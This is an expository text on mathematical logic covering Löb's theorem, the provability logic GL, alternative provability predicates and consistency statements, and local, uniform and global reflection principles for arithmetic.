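Let P(x) be x ≠ t ∧ Prov_T(x), where t is a term for the code of the sentence P(t). T refutes P(t), because its first conjunct is t ≠ t. If T is consistent, P(t) is therefore not a theorem, and P(x) still holds of exactly the codes of T's theorems. So P(t) asserts its own provability, as expressed by P, and T refutes it.

Henkin rejected this answer in his 1954 review of Kreisel's paper, objecting that a formula can be true of the same numbers as "x is provable" and still express a different proposition. He wanted to know about the standard formula, "there is a proof of x". Kreisel's kind of example violates Löb's condition D2. If K is the sentence coded by t, then T proves P(⌜0=1 → K⌝), since everything follows from 0 = 1, and it refutes P(⌜K⌝). If P satisfied D2, T could conclude ¬P(⌜0=1⌝) and so prove Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent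 T.

An earlier version of Löb's paper only answered Henkin's question. The referee noticed that the method gave a general theorem. When Visser later asked him, Henkin confirmed that he had been the referee.

Löb's answer applies to every sentence that T proves equivalent to its own provability, however one constructs it. Halbach and Visser point out that this is unusual. If a sentence instead asserts its own truth, using the truth predicate for Σ1 sentences in place of Prov_T, then whether T proves it, refutes it or does neither depends on the coding and on how one constructs the sentence.

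### The formalised theorem and the logic GL

T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself. For every φ, it proves

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

Call this sentence S. By the plain theorem, T proves S if it proves □S → S, and the following argument for □S → S goes through in T. Suppose □S and □(□φ → φ), the antecedent of S. By D3, the second supposition gives □□(□φ → φ). By D2, this and □S give □□φ. By D2 again, □□φ and □(□φ → φ) give □φ, the consequent of S. So T proves □S → S, and therefore proves S.

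Substituting 0 = 1 for φ in the formalised version of Löb's theorem gives □Con(T) → □(0=1), which *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) calls the formalised second incompleteness theorem. Its contrapositive is Con(T) → ¬□Con(T). When T is PA, this means PA proves that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA), but PA cannot prove that it is consistent.

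The formalised theorem is the main axiom of GL, the modal logic of provability, named after Gödel and Löb. The formulas of GL are built from letters p, q and so on, the usual connectives, and □. Its other axioms are the tautologies and D2, and its rules are modus ponens and "from A, infer □A", which corresponds to D1. D3 need not be an axiom because it follows from the others. If GL proves a formula, then replacing its letters by any sentences of arithmetic, and □ by Prov_PA, gives a theorem of PA. Solovay (1976) proved the converse in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*: if GL does not prove a formula, some replacement turns it into a sentence that PA does not prove. A program can decide whether GL proves a given formula, but no program can do this for PA. Solovay's proof uses the fact that any formula GL does not prove is false at the root of some finite tree of "possible worlds",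 and it represents the tree in arithmetic with self-referential sentences. Pakhomov (2017) proved the result without such sentences in *Solovay Completeness without Fixed Points*. According to Verbrugge, GL is also the provability logic of every Σ1-sound theory that contains EA, given a natural provability predicate. The formula □p → p is not a theorem of GL, and adding □A → A for every A makes the logic inconsistent.

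GL also explains why Henkin's sentence H and Gödel's sentence G are each equivalent in T to a sentence without self-reference. H is equivalent to 0 = 0, and G is equivalent to Con(T). Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that this always happens when a sentence refers to itself only inside □. For example, a sentence N that is equivalent to the provability of its own negation is also equivalent to ¬Con(T).

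### Misreadings of the second theorem

The second theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The lack of a proof is what one should expect of a consistent theory, so it is no reason to doubt that PA is consistent, although people sometimes take it as one. If PA did prove Con(PA), the derivations above would convert that proof into a proof of 0 = 1.

A few mathematicians have doubted PA on other grounds. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) describes a 2010 lecture in which the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky asked the audience to take seriously the possibility that PA is inconsistent. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that even a small part of a theory much weaker than PA is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each found a fatal error in the proof, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

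Despite the second incompleteness theorem, the consistency of PA has a very short proof. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, the rules of logic preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is not true, so PA does not prove it. PA cannot formalise this argument as it stands, because it has no truth predicate that works for all its sentences. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, so ZFC proves Con(PA). Chow remarks that mathematicians would ordinarily regard a statement with such a proof as settled.

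Someone who doubts PA may object that ZFC assumes far more than PA does. The second theorem rules out a proof of Con(PA) only in theories whose theorems are all theorems of PA. A theory may be weaker than PA in some respects and stronger in others, so the second theorem doesn't imply that every proof of Con(PA) must use a theory stronger than PA and is therefore circular. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved Con(PA) using only primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of calculations, and one principle that PA does not prove.

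Chow states the principle in terms of finite lists whose entries are themselves lists and never increase from left to right. The lists are compared using a kind of dictionary order. The smallest is the empty list, [], followed by [[]], [[],[]], [[],[],[]] and so on. The list [[[]]] is larger than all of these, and there are larger ones still. The principle is that every descending sequence of these lists ends. For example, a sequence that starts at [[[]]] must go next to a list containing some number of copies of [], perhaps a million, and can then take at most a million more steps. One can decide whether to accept this principle without first accepting induction for every formula of arithmetic. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) mentions another proof, by Gödel, that uses higher-order constructions instead.

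A consistency proof can be no more convincing than its assumptions. For example, PA + Con(PA) proves Con(PA) in one line, since Con(PA) is one of its axioms, but this proof would not persuade anyone who doubted that PA is consistent.

The consistency proof that the second theorem rules out would not help someone who doubts the theory, since an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. Chow adds that anyone who doubts the theory would have the same doubts about the proof. Every proof assumes something, so requiring a consistency proof for each assumption would never end. Chow observes that this was obvious without Gödel's theorem.

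In a 1951 lecture, which Schwarz quotes, Gödel argued that someone who sees that a theory's axioms are correct also sees that the theory is consistent, and that this insight cannot be derived from the axioms. He concluded that nobody can consistently claim, of a particular well-defined system, both to see with certainty that it is correct and to believe that it contains all of mathematics.

The theorem shows only that PA does not prove the sentence Con(PA). *Provability of Consistency* (2026) accepts this result but disputes the usual conclusion that no proof of PA's consistency can be formalised in PA. It argues that Con(PA) is not equivalent in PA to Hilbert's original notion of consistency.

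## Formulas that pick out the right theorems but misstate consistency

The second incompleteness theorem concerns Con(T), a sentence that uses the standard provability predicate Prov_T. Other formulas are true of exactly the same numbers as Prov_T, but PA proves the "consistency" sentences built from some of them.

The Polish logician Andrzej Mostowski gave a very short example. In an equivalent form, it is

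Prov_T(x) ∧ x ≠ ⌜0=1⌝

If T is consistent, 0 = 1 is not a theorem, so the second part excludes nothing and the formula is true of exactly the theorems of T. PA proves that the formula is false of ⌜0=1⌝ using only the fact that ⌜0=1⌝ equals itself, so the proof does not depend on whether T proves 0 = 1.

Mostowski's formula is Σ1 and satisfies D1 and D3, so it must violate D2, as Kurahashi noted in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019). Henkin's example for Kreisel also fails D2, because otherwise T could prove Con(T).

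### Rosser's predicate

Rosser's sentence R of 1936 compares the proofs of R with the proofs of ¬R. The same comparison gives a predicate. Write neg(x) for the code of the negation of the formula coded by x:

RProv_T(x) := ∃y (Prf_T(y, x) ∧ ∀z ≤ y ¬Prf_T(z, neg(x)))

A sentence satisfies RProv_T if it has a proof and its negation has no smaller proof. In a consistent theory, no theorem has a provable negation, so the extra condition again excludes no theorems.

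Let T be PA. PA refutes RProv_PA(⌜0=1⌝) by a finite check:

1. PA proves 0 ≠ 1. Let k be the code of such a proof. PA verifies by calculation that k codes a proof of 0 ≠ 1.
2. Suppose some y codes a proof of 0 = 1 and no number up to y codes a proof of 0 ≠ 1. Then y is smaller than k.
3. PA checks 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1, and finds that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.
4. So there is no such y.

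So PA has proved only that no proof of 0 = 1 comes before every proof of 0 ≠ 1. A proof of 0 = 1 with a code larger than k would make PA inconsistent but would not make this sentence false.

By the second incompleteness theorem, RProv_T cannot satisfy both D2 and D3. In a model of T + ¬Con(T), every sentence has a "proof", and so does its negation. RProv_T then holds of φ only if the first proof of φ comes before the first proof of ¬φ. D2 fails if φ and φ → ψ both meet this condition but ψ does not, which may happen in such a model.

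Whether a sentence's proof comes before any proof of its negation depends on how the codes order the proofs. Kurahashi reviews results on different orders. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found Rosser predicates that satisfy neither D2 nor D3. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna found some that satisfy D2, as did Toshiyasu Arai, who also found some that satisfy D3. PA can prove that all these orders list the same theorems, so the differences come entirely from the comparison of proofs.

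No ordering of proofs gives a Rosser predicate that satisfies formalised Σ1-completeness. Let σ be a Σ1 sentence equivalent to "there is a proof of ¬σ and no smaller proof of σ". If σ is true, a proof of ¬σ comes before any proof of σ, so RProv_T(⌜σ⌝) is false. This argument can be formalised in T, so T proves RProv_T(⌜σ⌝) → ¬σ. If T also proved σ → RProv_T(⌜σ⌝), it would prove σ → ¬σ, and hence ¬σ. Since T is consistent, there would then be a proof of ¬σ and none of σ, so σ would be true. But T proves every true Σ1 sentence, so it would also prove σ, contradicting its consistency.

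### Feferman's listing of the axioms

One can also leave the definition of a proof alone and change only the formula that picks out the axioms. Feferman did this in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960). The idea is to count a sentence as an axiom only if the axioms up to that point are consistent:

Ax′(x) := Ax_PA(x) ∧ "the axioms of PA with codes up to x are consistent"

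For each particular number n, only finitely many axioms have codes up to n, and PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. So PA proves Ax′(n) if n codes an axiom and refutes it otherwise.

Let Prov′ be the provability predicate built in the usual way from Ax′. PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense:

1. Suppose y codes a proof of 0 = 1 from sentences that satisfy Ax′.
2. The proof uses at least one such sentence, because PA can prove that logic alone does not yield 0 = 1. Let m be the largest code among the axioms it uses.
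3. Since m satisfies Ax′, the axioms of PA up to m are consistent.
4. But y uses only axioms up to m, and it ends in 0 = 1. This is a contradiction.

In a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), there is a smallest x such that the axioms up to x are inconsistent. Ax′ leaves out every axiom from x on. This x is nonstandard, so Ax′ still includes every standard axiom. PA cannot prove that Ax′ leaves nothing out, since it would then prove Con(PA).

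Prov′ satisfies D1 because a proof in PA uses finitely many axioms, each of which PA can show to be on the list. It satisfies D2 because two proofs can be joined just as before. D3 fails because of the complexity of the listing. "The axioms up to x are consistent" is Π1, so Ax′ is Π1 as well, and putting "there is a proof" in front makes Prov′ a Σ2 formula. Formalised Σ1-completeness therefore does not apply to it. D3 would require PA to prove that every axiom on the list is provably on the list, including axioms with nonstandard codes.

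Feferman also used the listing to show that PA + ¬Con(PA) is interpretable in PA, as he recalled in *My route to arithmetization*. This means that one can translate the sentences of the first theory so that its axioms become theorems of the second. The logician Per Lindström later pointed out that this result has a two-line proof.

### Three ways to state consistency

From here on, □φ abbreviates P(⌜φ⌝), where P is whichever Σ1 provability predicate is under discussion. Logicians have used at least three sentences to express consistency:

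- Con_H, used by Hilbert and Bernays: no formula is provable together with its negation.
- Con_L, the usual choice since Löb: 0 = 1 is not provable.
- Con_G, used by Gödel in 1931: some formula is not provable.

Con_H implies Con_L, because 0 ≠ 1 is provable by D1. Con_L implies Con_G, because 0 = 1 is then an unprovable formula. Both converses hold for the standard predicate. For Mostowski's predicate, Con_L does not imply Con_H, because T trivially proves Con_L but does not prove Con_H.

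Each sentence therefore has its own version of the second incompleteness theorem. Kurahashi worked out which conditions prevent a consistent T from proving which sentence. D1 always holds, so the table omits it. M is the first condition of Hilbert and Bernays: if T proves φ → ψ, then T proves □φ → □ψ.

| Sentence | Conditions that make it unprovable | Conditions that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Con_H | Hilbert and Bernays's; Jeroslow's; M and D3 | D2 alone; D3 alone |
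| Con_L | D2 and D3 | Hilbert and Bernays's; Jeroslow's; M and D3 |
| Con_G | Montagna's | D2 and D3 |

Conditions that make a sentence unprovable also make any stronger sentence unprovable. For example, D2 and D3 together make Con_L unprovable, so they also make the stronger Con_H unprovable.

Robert Jeroslow's condition, formalised Σ1-completeness, prevents a consistent T from proving Con_H, even without D2. Let σ be a Σ1 sentence for which T proves σ ↔ □¬σ. By this condition, T proves σ → □σ, so σ implies that both σ and ¬σ are provable, which contradicts Con_H. If T proved Con_H, it would therefore prove ¬σ. By D1 it would then prove □¬σ, and hence σ, so it would be inconsistent.

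The entries for D2 alone and D3 alone come from Arai's Rosser predicates. Arai removed double negations before comparing proofs, so that proofs of a formula are always compared directly with proofs of its negation. Each predicate therefore holds for at most one of the two formulas. PA can prove this, so PA proves Con_H.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most surprising, because D1, D2 and D3 are the conditions that textbooks usually give, and they do not yield the theorem as Gödel stated it. Kurahashi's counterexample is the following predicate:

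P(x) := there is a proof y of x such that, for every z < y that codes a proof of 0 = 1, x codes a Σz formula

If T is consistent, there is no such z and the restriction has no effect. PA does not decide whether T is consistent, but it can prove Con_G for P, the statement that some formula does not satisfy P, by considering both cases. If T is consistent, then 0 = 1 is not provable, so it does not satisfy P. If some z codes a proof of 0 = 1, then any formula too complex to be Σz has a code larger than z, and so does any proof of it. The restriction therefore applies, and the formula does not satisfy P.

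D1, D2 and D3 do not distinguish P from Prov_T, because each instance of them concerns particular standard formulas, and for each such formula φ, PA proves P(⌜φ⌝) ↔ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝). Each φ is Σn for some standard number n, and PA proves that no number below n codes a proof of 0 = 1, so φ is simple enough to pass the restriction for every z. The predicates can disagree only about nonstandard "formulas".

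Montagna's conditions quantify over all formulas inside T. They require T to prove that every logical axiom is provable, and that for all formulas x and y, if x → y and x are provable, so is y. Using the logical truth x → (¬x → y), T can then prove that if some formula and its negation are both provable, every formula is. Con_G therefore implies Con_H, and all three sentences are equivalent. Kurahashi's predicate P satisfies the quantified version of modus ponens, but T cannot prove that every logical axiom satisfies P, since some of those axioms would be too complex if T had a proof of 0 = 1.

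### Getting by with less than D2

*Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi 2025) weakens the conditions for Con_L. D2 is equivalent to M together with a condition C, that T proves □φ ∧ □ψ → □(φ ∧ ψ). M can be replaced with a weaker condition E, that if T proves φ ↔ ψ, then T proves □φ ↔ □ψ. Under E, T may prove φ → ψ without proving □φ → □ψ.

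Gödel's route to the second theorem still works with E, C and D3. Let G be a sentence for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. T proves:

1. □G → □¬□G, by E
2. □G → □□G, by D3
3. □G → □(□G ∧ ¬□G), from lines 1 and 2 by C
4. □G → □(0=1), by E, because T proves that a contradiction is equivalent to 0 = 1

If T proved Con_L, it would prove ¬□G, then G, and by D1 also □G. So a consistent T does not prove Con_L. None of the three conditions is redundant. For instance, Mostowski's formula satisfies C and D3.

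The new set of conditions is strictly weaker than D2 and D3. Kurahashi constructed a predicate □ that satisfies E, C and D3, but for which T proves ¬□ξ for a certain sentence ξ. This predicate does not satisfy M. Since 0 = 1 implies every sentence, T proves 0 = 1 → ξ. If M held, T would therefore also prove ¬□(0=1), which is Con_L, and the argument above rules this out.

The same paper showed that Hilbert and Bernays did not need M, because their other two conditions, on substituting numerals and on calculations, already block Con_H. This answered a question Kurahashi had left open. Nobody knows whether the transfer rule, the version of M with variables, blocks Con_L.

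Modal logic can also separate some of these versions of consistency. In GL, "0 = 1 is not provable" and the schema "φ and ¬φ are not both provable" are equivalent because GL contains D2. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2022) therefore studies weaker logics based on M, in which the two correspond to different axioms. For one Rosser predicate that satisfies M and D3, PA proves ¬□(0=1), but T does not prove every instance of the schema.

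### What makes a formula express consistency?

The fact that a formula is true of exactly the theorems guarantees very little else about it. According to Kogure and Kurahashi, the logic common to all provability predicates adds only one rule to propositional logic, D1, which lets us infer □A from A.

Even without a general account of what consistency sentences express, one can see a weakness in the predicates of Mostowski, Rosser and Feferman, since each is true of all the theorems of T only if T is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, Feferman's listing would leave out axioms, and Rosser's predicate would leave out any theorem whose negation had a smaller proof. To infer from PA's proof of ¬RProv_PA(⌜0=1⌝) that PA does not prove 0 = 1, one must therefore already know that PA is consistent, so the proof, though correct, does not support that conclusion.

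A general account is harder to find. One proposal is to accept a predicate only if T proves the derivability conditions for it, which excludes all three examples. D2 is easy to defend, because a notion of proof should be closed under modus ponens. D3 is harder to defend. Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2, so only D3 excludes it, and the main reason for insisting on D3 seems to be that the second theorem needs it. The conditions are also not sufficient, since x = x meets them but has nothing to do with proofs, and Kurahashi's P meets them while making Con_G provable. Weak theories raise the opposite difficulty. Franks (2005), in *The metamathematics of very weak arithmetics*, points out that the second theorem is provable for them only in nonstandard ways that bypass the usual conditions.

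Another view considers how the formula was constructed. Henkin held that a formula could be true of the right numbers and still express something else, and Feferman wanted formulas that follow the ordinary definitions closely enough for the theory to prove general facts about them. The usual way to make this precise is to require the axiom formula to be Σ1, because if a sentence is on a Σ1 list, a finite search can confirm it. Confirming membership in Feferman's list from its definition would require establishing a consistency claim, which no finite search can do. Given a Σ1 list, the standard construction yields D1, D2 and D3, and the second incompleteness theorem applies.

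But a Σ1 list can still be odd. Consider

Ax_PA(x) ∨ (x = ⌜0=1⌝ ∧ ¬Con(ZFC))

If ZFC is consistent, this formula is true of exactly the axioms of PA. But the consistency sentence built from it is equivalent to Con(ZFC), which is far stronger than Con(PA). The Σ1 requirement prevents PA from proving its own consistency through an unusual listing of its axioms, but it does not determine which sentence expresses PA's consistency. Such listings also cause problems when one adds consistency statements repeatedly.

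A third approach tries to avoid the arbitrary choices, or "coordinates", altogether. Grabmayr's results on numberings and Visser's on finitely axiomatised theories partly achieve this, but neither settles the choice of axiom formula for PA. Cheng describes stating the second theorem independently of the axiom formula as an important open problem. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) adds that choices made early can affect those made later.

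Sergei Artemov rejects the assumption behind all these proposals that a single arithmetical sentence has to express the consistency of PA. *The Provability of Consistency* argues that Hilbert's original claim was about finite sequences of formulas, and that one can prove it by methods formalisable in PA without first turning it into Con(PA).

The standard provability predicate of PA satisfies the derivability conditions and is constructed in the natural way, and most logicians use Con(PA) to express the consistency of PA. The difference between these two criteria matters most for weak theories and unusual predicates, where claims that a theory proves its own consistency tend to arise.

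### Checking a claimed proof of self-consistency

When someone claims that a theory proves its own consistency, these questions usually locate the reason:

1. **How strong is the theory?** Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency in its standard formulation. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), they cannot prove that every number has a successor.
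2. **What exactly does the theory prove?** It may be Con_H, Con_L, Con_G or an infinite list of separate sentences.
3. **How does the formula pick out the axioms?** Look for a listing that is not Σ1, or one with a consistency condition built in.
4. **Does the definition of a proof contain an extra test?** Comparing each proof with proofs of the negation, or excluding 0 = 1 by name, can make the result trivial.
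5. **Which derivability conditions can the theory prove?** For Con_L, check E, C and D3. For Con_G, check also that the theory proves every logical axiom to be provable.
6. **Why does the formula describe this theory?** If the answer assumes that the theory is consistent, the proof cannot be a reason to believe it.

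## Stating trust in a theory as a reflection principle

Con(T) states only that T does not prove 0 = 1, but someone who relies on T usually expects all its theorems to be true. The language of arithmetic cannot express this directly as "for every x, if x codes a theorem of T, then x codes a true sentence", because by Tarski's theorem it has no formula for truth. Kreisel and Lévy's *Reflection principles and their use for establishing the complexity of axiomatic systems* (1968) therefore uses a separate axiom for each sentence φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". Each axiom refers to φ by its code in the premise and has φ itself as the conclusion, so it needs no truth predicate.

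### Local, uniform and global reflection

From here on, T contains EA, and □φ again stands for Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) with the standard provability predicate. There are three main forms of reflection for T:

- Local reflection, Rfn(T), has the axiom □φ → φ for each sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection, RFN(T), has the axiom ∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)) for each formula φ(x).
- Global reflection is the single sentence ∀x (Prov_T(x) → Tr(x)), where x ranges over codes of arithmetical sentences and Tr is a new symbol for truth.

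Uniform reflection includes local reflection, since φ need not contain x. One can restrict either schema to a class of formulas. For example, Rfn_Σ1(T) has the axiom □φ → φ only for Σ1 sentences φ, and RFN_Σ1(T) is the uniform schema for Σ1 formulas.

To see how local and uniform reflection differ, consider a process on finite lists of numbers that Beklemishev, in *Calibrating Provability Logic*, describes. At step k, counting from 0, it changes the list as follows:

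- If the list begins with 0, delete that 0.
- If the list begins with n + 1, change this number to n. Take the block made up of this n and the unbroken run of numbers larger than n that comes right after it. Replace the block with k + 2 copies of itself.

The list 1 1 becomes 0 1 0 1, then 1 0 1, then 0 0 0 0 0 1, and is empty after 19 steps. The one-element list 2 takes 51 steps to become empty. The Worm principle states that every list eventually becomes empty, which is true but not provable in PA.

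Let W(x) be the formula "the list coded by x eventually becomes empty". For each number n, W(n) is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. PA can also verify a general procedure for constructing these proofs, so it proves ∀x Prov_PA(⌜W(ẋ)⌝). Uniform reflection then gives ∀x W(x) in one step. Local reflection gives only W(0), W(1), W(2) and so on, one axiom at a time, and PA already proves each of these.

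Adding the local reflection principle Rfn(PA) to PA is not enough to prove the Worm principle. For each φ, either PA proves φ, and hence □φ → φ, or ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence, which implies □φ → φ. Any proof from Rfn(PA) therefore turns into a proof from PA and finitely many true Π1 sentences. Let π be their conjunction, and suppose that PA + π proves the Worm principle. Beklemishev showed that the Worm principle is equivalent to uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas over PA. Since ¬π is Σ1, PA + π then proves □¬π → ¬π. It also proves π, so it proves ¬□¬π, which states that PA + π is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + π is then inconsistent, which is impossible because PA is sound and π is true.

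Adding local reflection repeatedly does not help either. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2024) restates Feferman's theorem that such iterations prove exactly what PA proves with all true Π1 sentences as extra axioms.

Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, remarks that uniform reflection does not look like a statement of soundness. Over PA it is equivalent to the schema

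∀x Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → ∀x φ(x)

which is a formal version of the infinite rule "from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, infer ∀x φ(x)". Some theories tolerate local reflection but not this rule. One of Halbach's examples adds to arithmetic a new predicate P with the axioms P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, together with ∃x ¬P(x). If the arithmetic is PA, the theory is consistent, because any finite number of these axioms hold when P is true of just the numbers they mention. For the same reason it stays consistent with any true sentences of arithmetic, and so with its own local reflection schema. However, the theory proves that each P(n) is provable, so uniform reflection gives ∀x P(x), a contradiction.

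### Reflection in a single sentence

In *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, Łełyk (2021) calls global reflection the most natural way to express trust in a theory. The principle also covers theorems that nobody has identified. For example, if someone knows only that the next sentence a machine prints will be a theorem of T, they can conclude from global reflection that it will be true.

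The other consequences of global reflection depend on the axioms for Tr. Without any, Tr could mean "provable in T", and global reflection would be trivial. If the axioms are Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for each arithmetical sentence φ, global reflection implies local reflection. If they are ∀x (Tr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) ↔ φ(x)) for each formula φ(x), it implies uniform reflection. Halbach's rule of thumb is that global reflection with axioms of these kinds is no stronger than the corresponding local or uniform principle. Stronger axioms describe how the truth of a sentence depends on the truth of its parts. PA with these axioms and induction for formulas containing Tr proves global reflection for PA, by showing that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth.

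Uniform reflection for a limited class needs no new symbol, because arithmetic has a truth predicate for each level of the hierarchy. Beklemishev (2013), in *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles*, writes RFN_Πn(T) as one sentence:

for every Πn sentence x, if Prov_T(x), then x is true

Here "true" abbreviates the truth predicate for Πn sentences. The full schema RFN(T) is equivalent to all these sentences together, for n ≥ 1.

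Uniform reflection for Σn formulas implies uniform reflection for Πn+1 formulas. Suppose T proves ∀y σ(x, y) for some number x, where σ is Σn. Then T proves σ(x, y) for each y, so by reflection σ(x, y) is true for each y, and ∀y σ(x, y) follows. RFN_Σ1(T) therefore guarantees that if T proves that a program halts on every input, the program does halt on every input. The argument does not work for local reflection because it puts a variable inside the quoted formula.

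### Consistency is reflection for Π1 sentences

Con(T) is equivalent to Rfn_Π1(T), the lowest level of the hierarchy. Deriving Con(T) from Rfn_Π1(T) requires only one axiom. The sentence 0 = 1 counts as Π1, so Rfn_Π1(T) contains □(0=1) → 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is refutable, we get ¬□(0=1), which is Con(T).

For the other direction, assume Con(T), and let φ be a Π1 sentence with □φ. Suppose for contradiction that φ is false.

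1. ¬φ is then a true Σ1 sentence.
2. By formalised Σ1-completeness, □¬φ.
3. From □φ and □¬φ, D2 gives □(0=1).
4. This contradicts Con(T), so φ is true.

The same argument works with a dotted variable, so Con(T) is also equivalent to RFN_Π1(T). This equivalence formalises why proponents of Hilbert's programme could hope to justify Π1 theorems by a consistency proof alone.

Step 2 is the only one that depends on the class of φ. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues, 2014) states more generally that consistency is equivalent to reflection for a class whenever the theory can prove that the negations of sentences in the class are provable if true. In the weak theory S¹₂, where formalised Σ1-completeness is an open problem, the class has to be smaller. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives the equivalence there for sentences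 stating that every number passes a particularly simple kind of test.

The argument fails for Σ1 sentences. If φ is Σ1 and false, then ¬φ is a true Π1 sentence, and T may not prove it. For example, Con(U) is true for the earlier theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA), but Rfn_Σ1(U) includes the false axiom "if U proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA)".

Σ1 reflection also goes beyond consistency for a sound theory such as PA. Take the axiom

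□¬Con(PA) → ¬Con(PA)

If PA + Con(PA) proved Rfn_Σ1(PA), it would also prove ¬□¬Con(PA), which states that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out, so Rfn_Σ1(PA) is strictly stronger than Con(PA).

Uniform Σ1 reflection can also be stated as the claim that T is consistent with every true Π1 sentence, which strengthens ordinary consistency. If T refuted a true Π1 sentence π, it would prove the false Σ1 sentence ¬π, contrary to reflection. Conversely, if T proves a false Σ1 sentence, it refutes that sentence's negation, which is a true Π1 sentence. Cordón-Franco and colleagues give the same equivalence between Σn reflection and consistency with every true Πn sentence, for every n.

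### What a theory proves of its own schema

By Löb's theorem, T proves the axiom □φ → φ of Rfn(T) if and only if it proves φ. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the whole schema.

Halbach gives a shorter proof of this last fact that uses only D1. Let G be Gödel's sentence, so that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved all of Rfn(T), then:

1. T proves □G → ¬G, from the equivalence.
2. T proves □G → G, from the schema.
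3. T proves ¬□G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. T proves G, from line 3 and the equivalence.
5. T proves □G, from line 4 by D1, which contradicts line 3.

Because the proof needs neither D2 nor D3, it also covers the unusual predicates of Rosser and Feferman. Such a predicate can make "consistency" provable in PA, but if PA is consistent, it cannot make every instance of the local schema provable. For example, PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, but if PA is consistent, there is some sentence φ for which it does not prove RProv_PA(⌜φ⌝) → φ.

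The theory T + Rfn(T) trivially proves Rfn(T), since it has those sentences as axioms. But those sentences are about proofs in T. The schema for proofs in T + Rfn(T) is different, and the new theory does not prove all of it if the new theory is consistent. The new theory may also be inconsistent. For example, U proves □(0=1) for its own provability predicate, so U + Rfn(U) proves 0 = 1.

### Reflection as a rule

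Instead of adding the axiom □φ → φ, one could add the rule

from □φ, infer φ

The rule is far weaker than the axioms, although both seem to express the same trust. The rule is the converse of D1. This converse already holds for every Σ1-sound theory, so adding the rule to such a theory yields no new theorems, however often one applies it. Adding the axioms to a consistent theory always yields a new theorem, Con(T).

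The rule applies only once T has proved □φ. The axiom is an implication, so one can also use it to conclude ¬□φ from ¬φ. The proof of Con(T) does this with 0 = 1 as φ, a sentence to which the rule never applies if T is Σ1-sound, because T then never proves □(0 = 1). Unlike the rule, the axiom also lets one assume that T proves φ and conclude φ under that assumption, before knowing whether T proves φ.

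In a theory that is not Σ1-sound, the rule can make the theory inconsistent. Smith's theory V, which is PA plus the axiom "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent", proves that it proves ¬Con(PA), although it does not. One application of the rule gives ¬Con(PA), which means that PA proves 0 = 1. Since V extends PA, V with the rule then proves □(0=1), and a second application gives 0 = 1.

The uniform version of the rule leads from ∀x Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) to ∀x φ(x), and it can add new theorems even to a sound theory. For example, PA proves ∀x Prov_PA(⌜W(ẋ)⌝), so a single application yields the Worm principle. Σ1-soundness does not make this rule redundant, because a Σ1-sound theory that proves the premise also proves each instance of φ but may not prove ∀x φ(x).

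### No bounded set of axioms is enough

Rfn(T) and RFN(T) contain infinitely many axioms, of ever greater complexity. Kreisel and Lévy showed that this is unavoidable. Let A be a set of sentences that are all Σn for some fixed n, and suppose T + A is consistent. Then:

- T + A does not prove all of RFN(T).
- If a machine can list A, then T + A does not prove all of Rfn(T).

The first part holds because RFN_Πn(T) is a single sentence. If T + A proved it, the proof would use only finitely many sentences of A. Let α be their conjunction. Since ¬α is equivalent to a Πn sentence, T + α would prove □¬α → ¬α, and therefore ¬□¬α, which expresses the consistency of T + α. So T + α would be inconsistent, and so would T + A.

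In the local case, the proofs of different axioms of Rfn(T) might use different members of A, so a single α may not cover them all. A self-referential sentence avoids this problem. Let D be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "T + A proves □D → D, and the members of A used in the first such proof are not all true." The truth predicate for Σn sentences makes this expressible. Suppose T + A proves □D → D, and let α be the conjunction of the members of A that the first proof uses.

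1. T can find this proof by calculation, so T proves D ↔ ¬α.
2. By D1 and D2, T proves □D ↔ □¬α.
3. T + α proves □D → D, and therefore □¬α → ¬α.
4. As before, T + α then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

Since T + A is consistent, it does not prove □D → D, which is one of the axioms of Rfn(T).

The condition that a machine can list A is necessary. No machine can list the set of all true Π1 sentences, but that set has bounded complexity and, over PA, proves every axiom of Rfn(PA), as the argument about the Worm principle showed.

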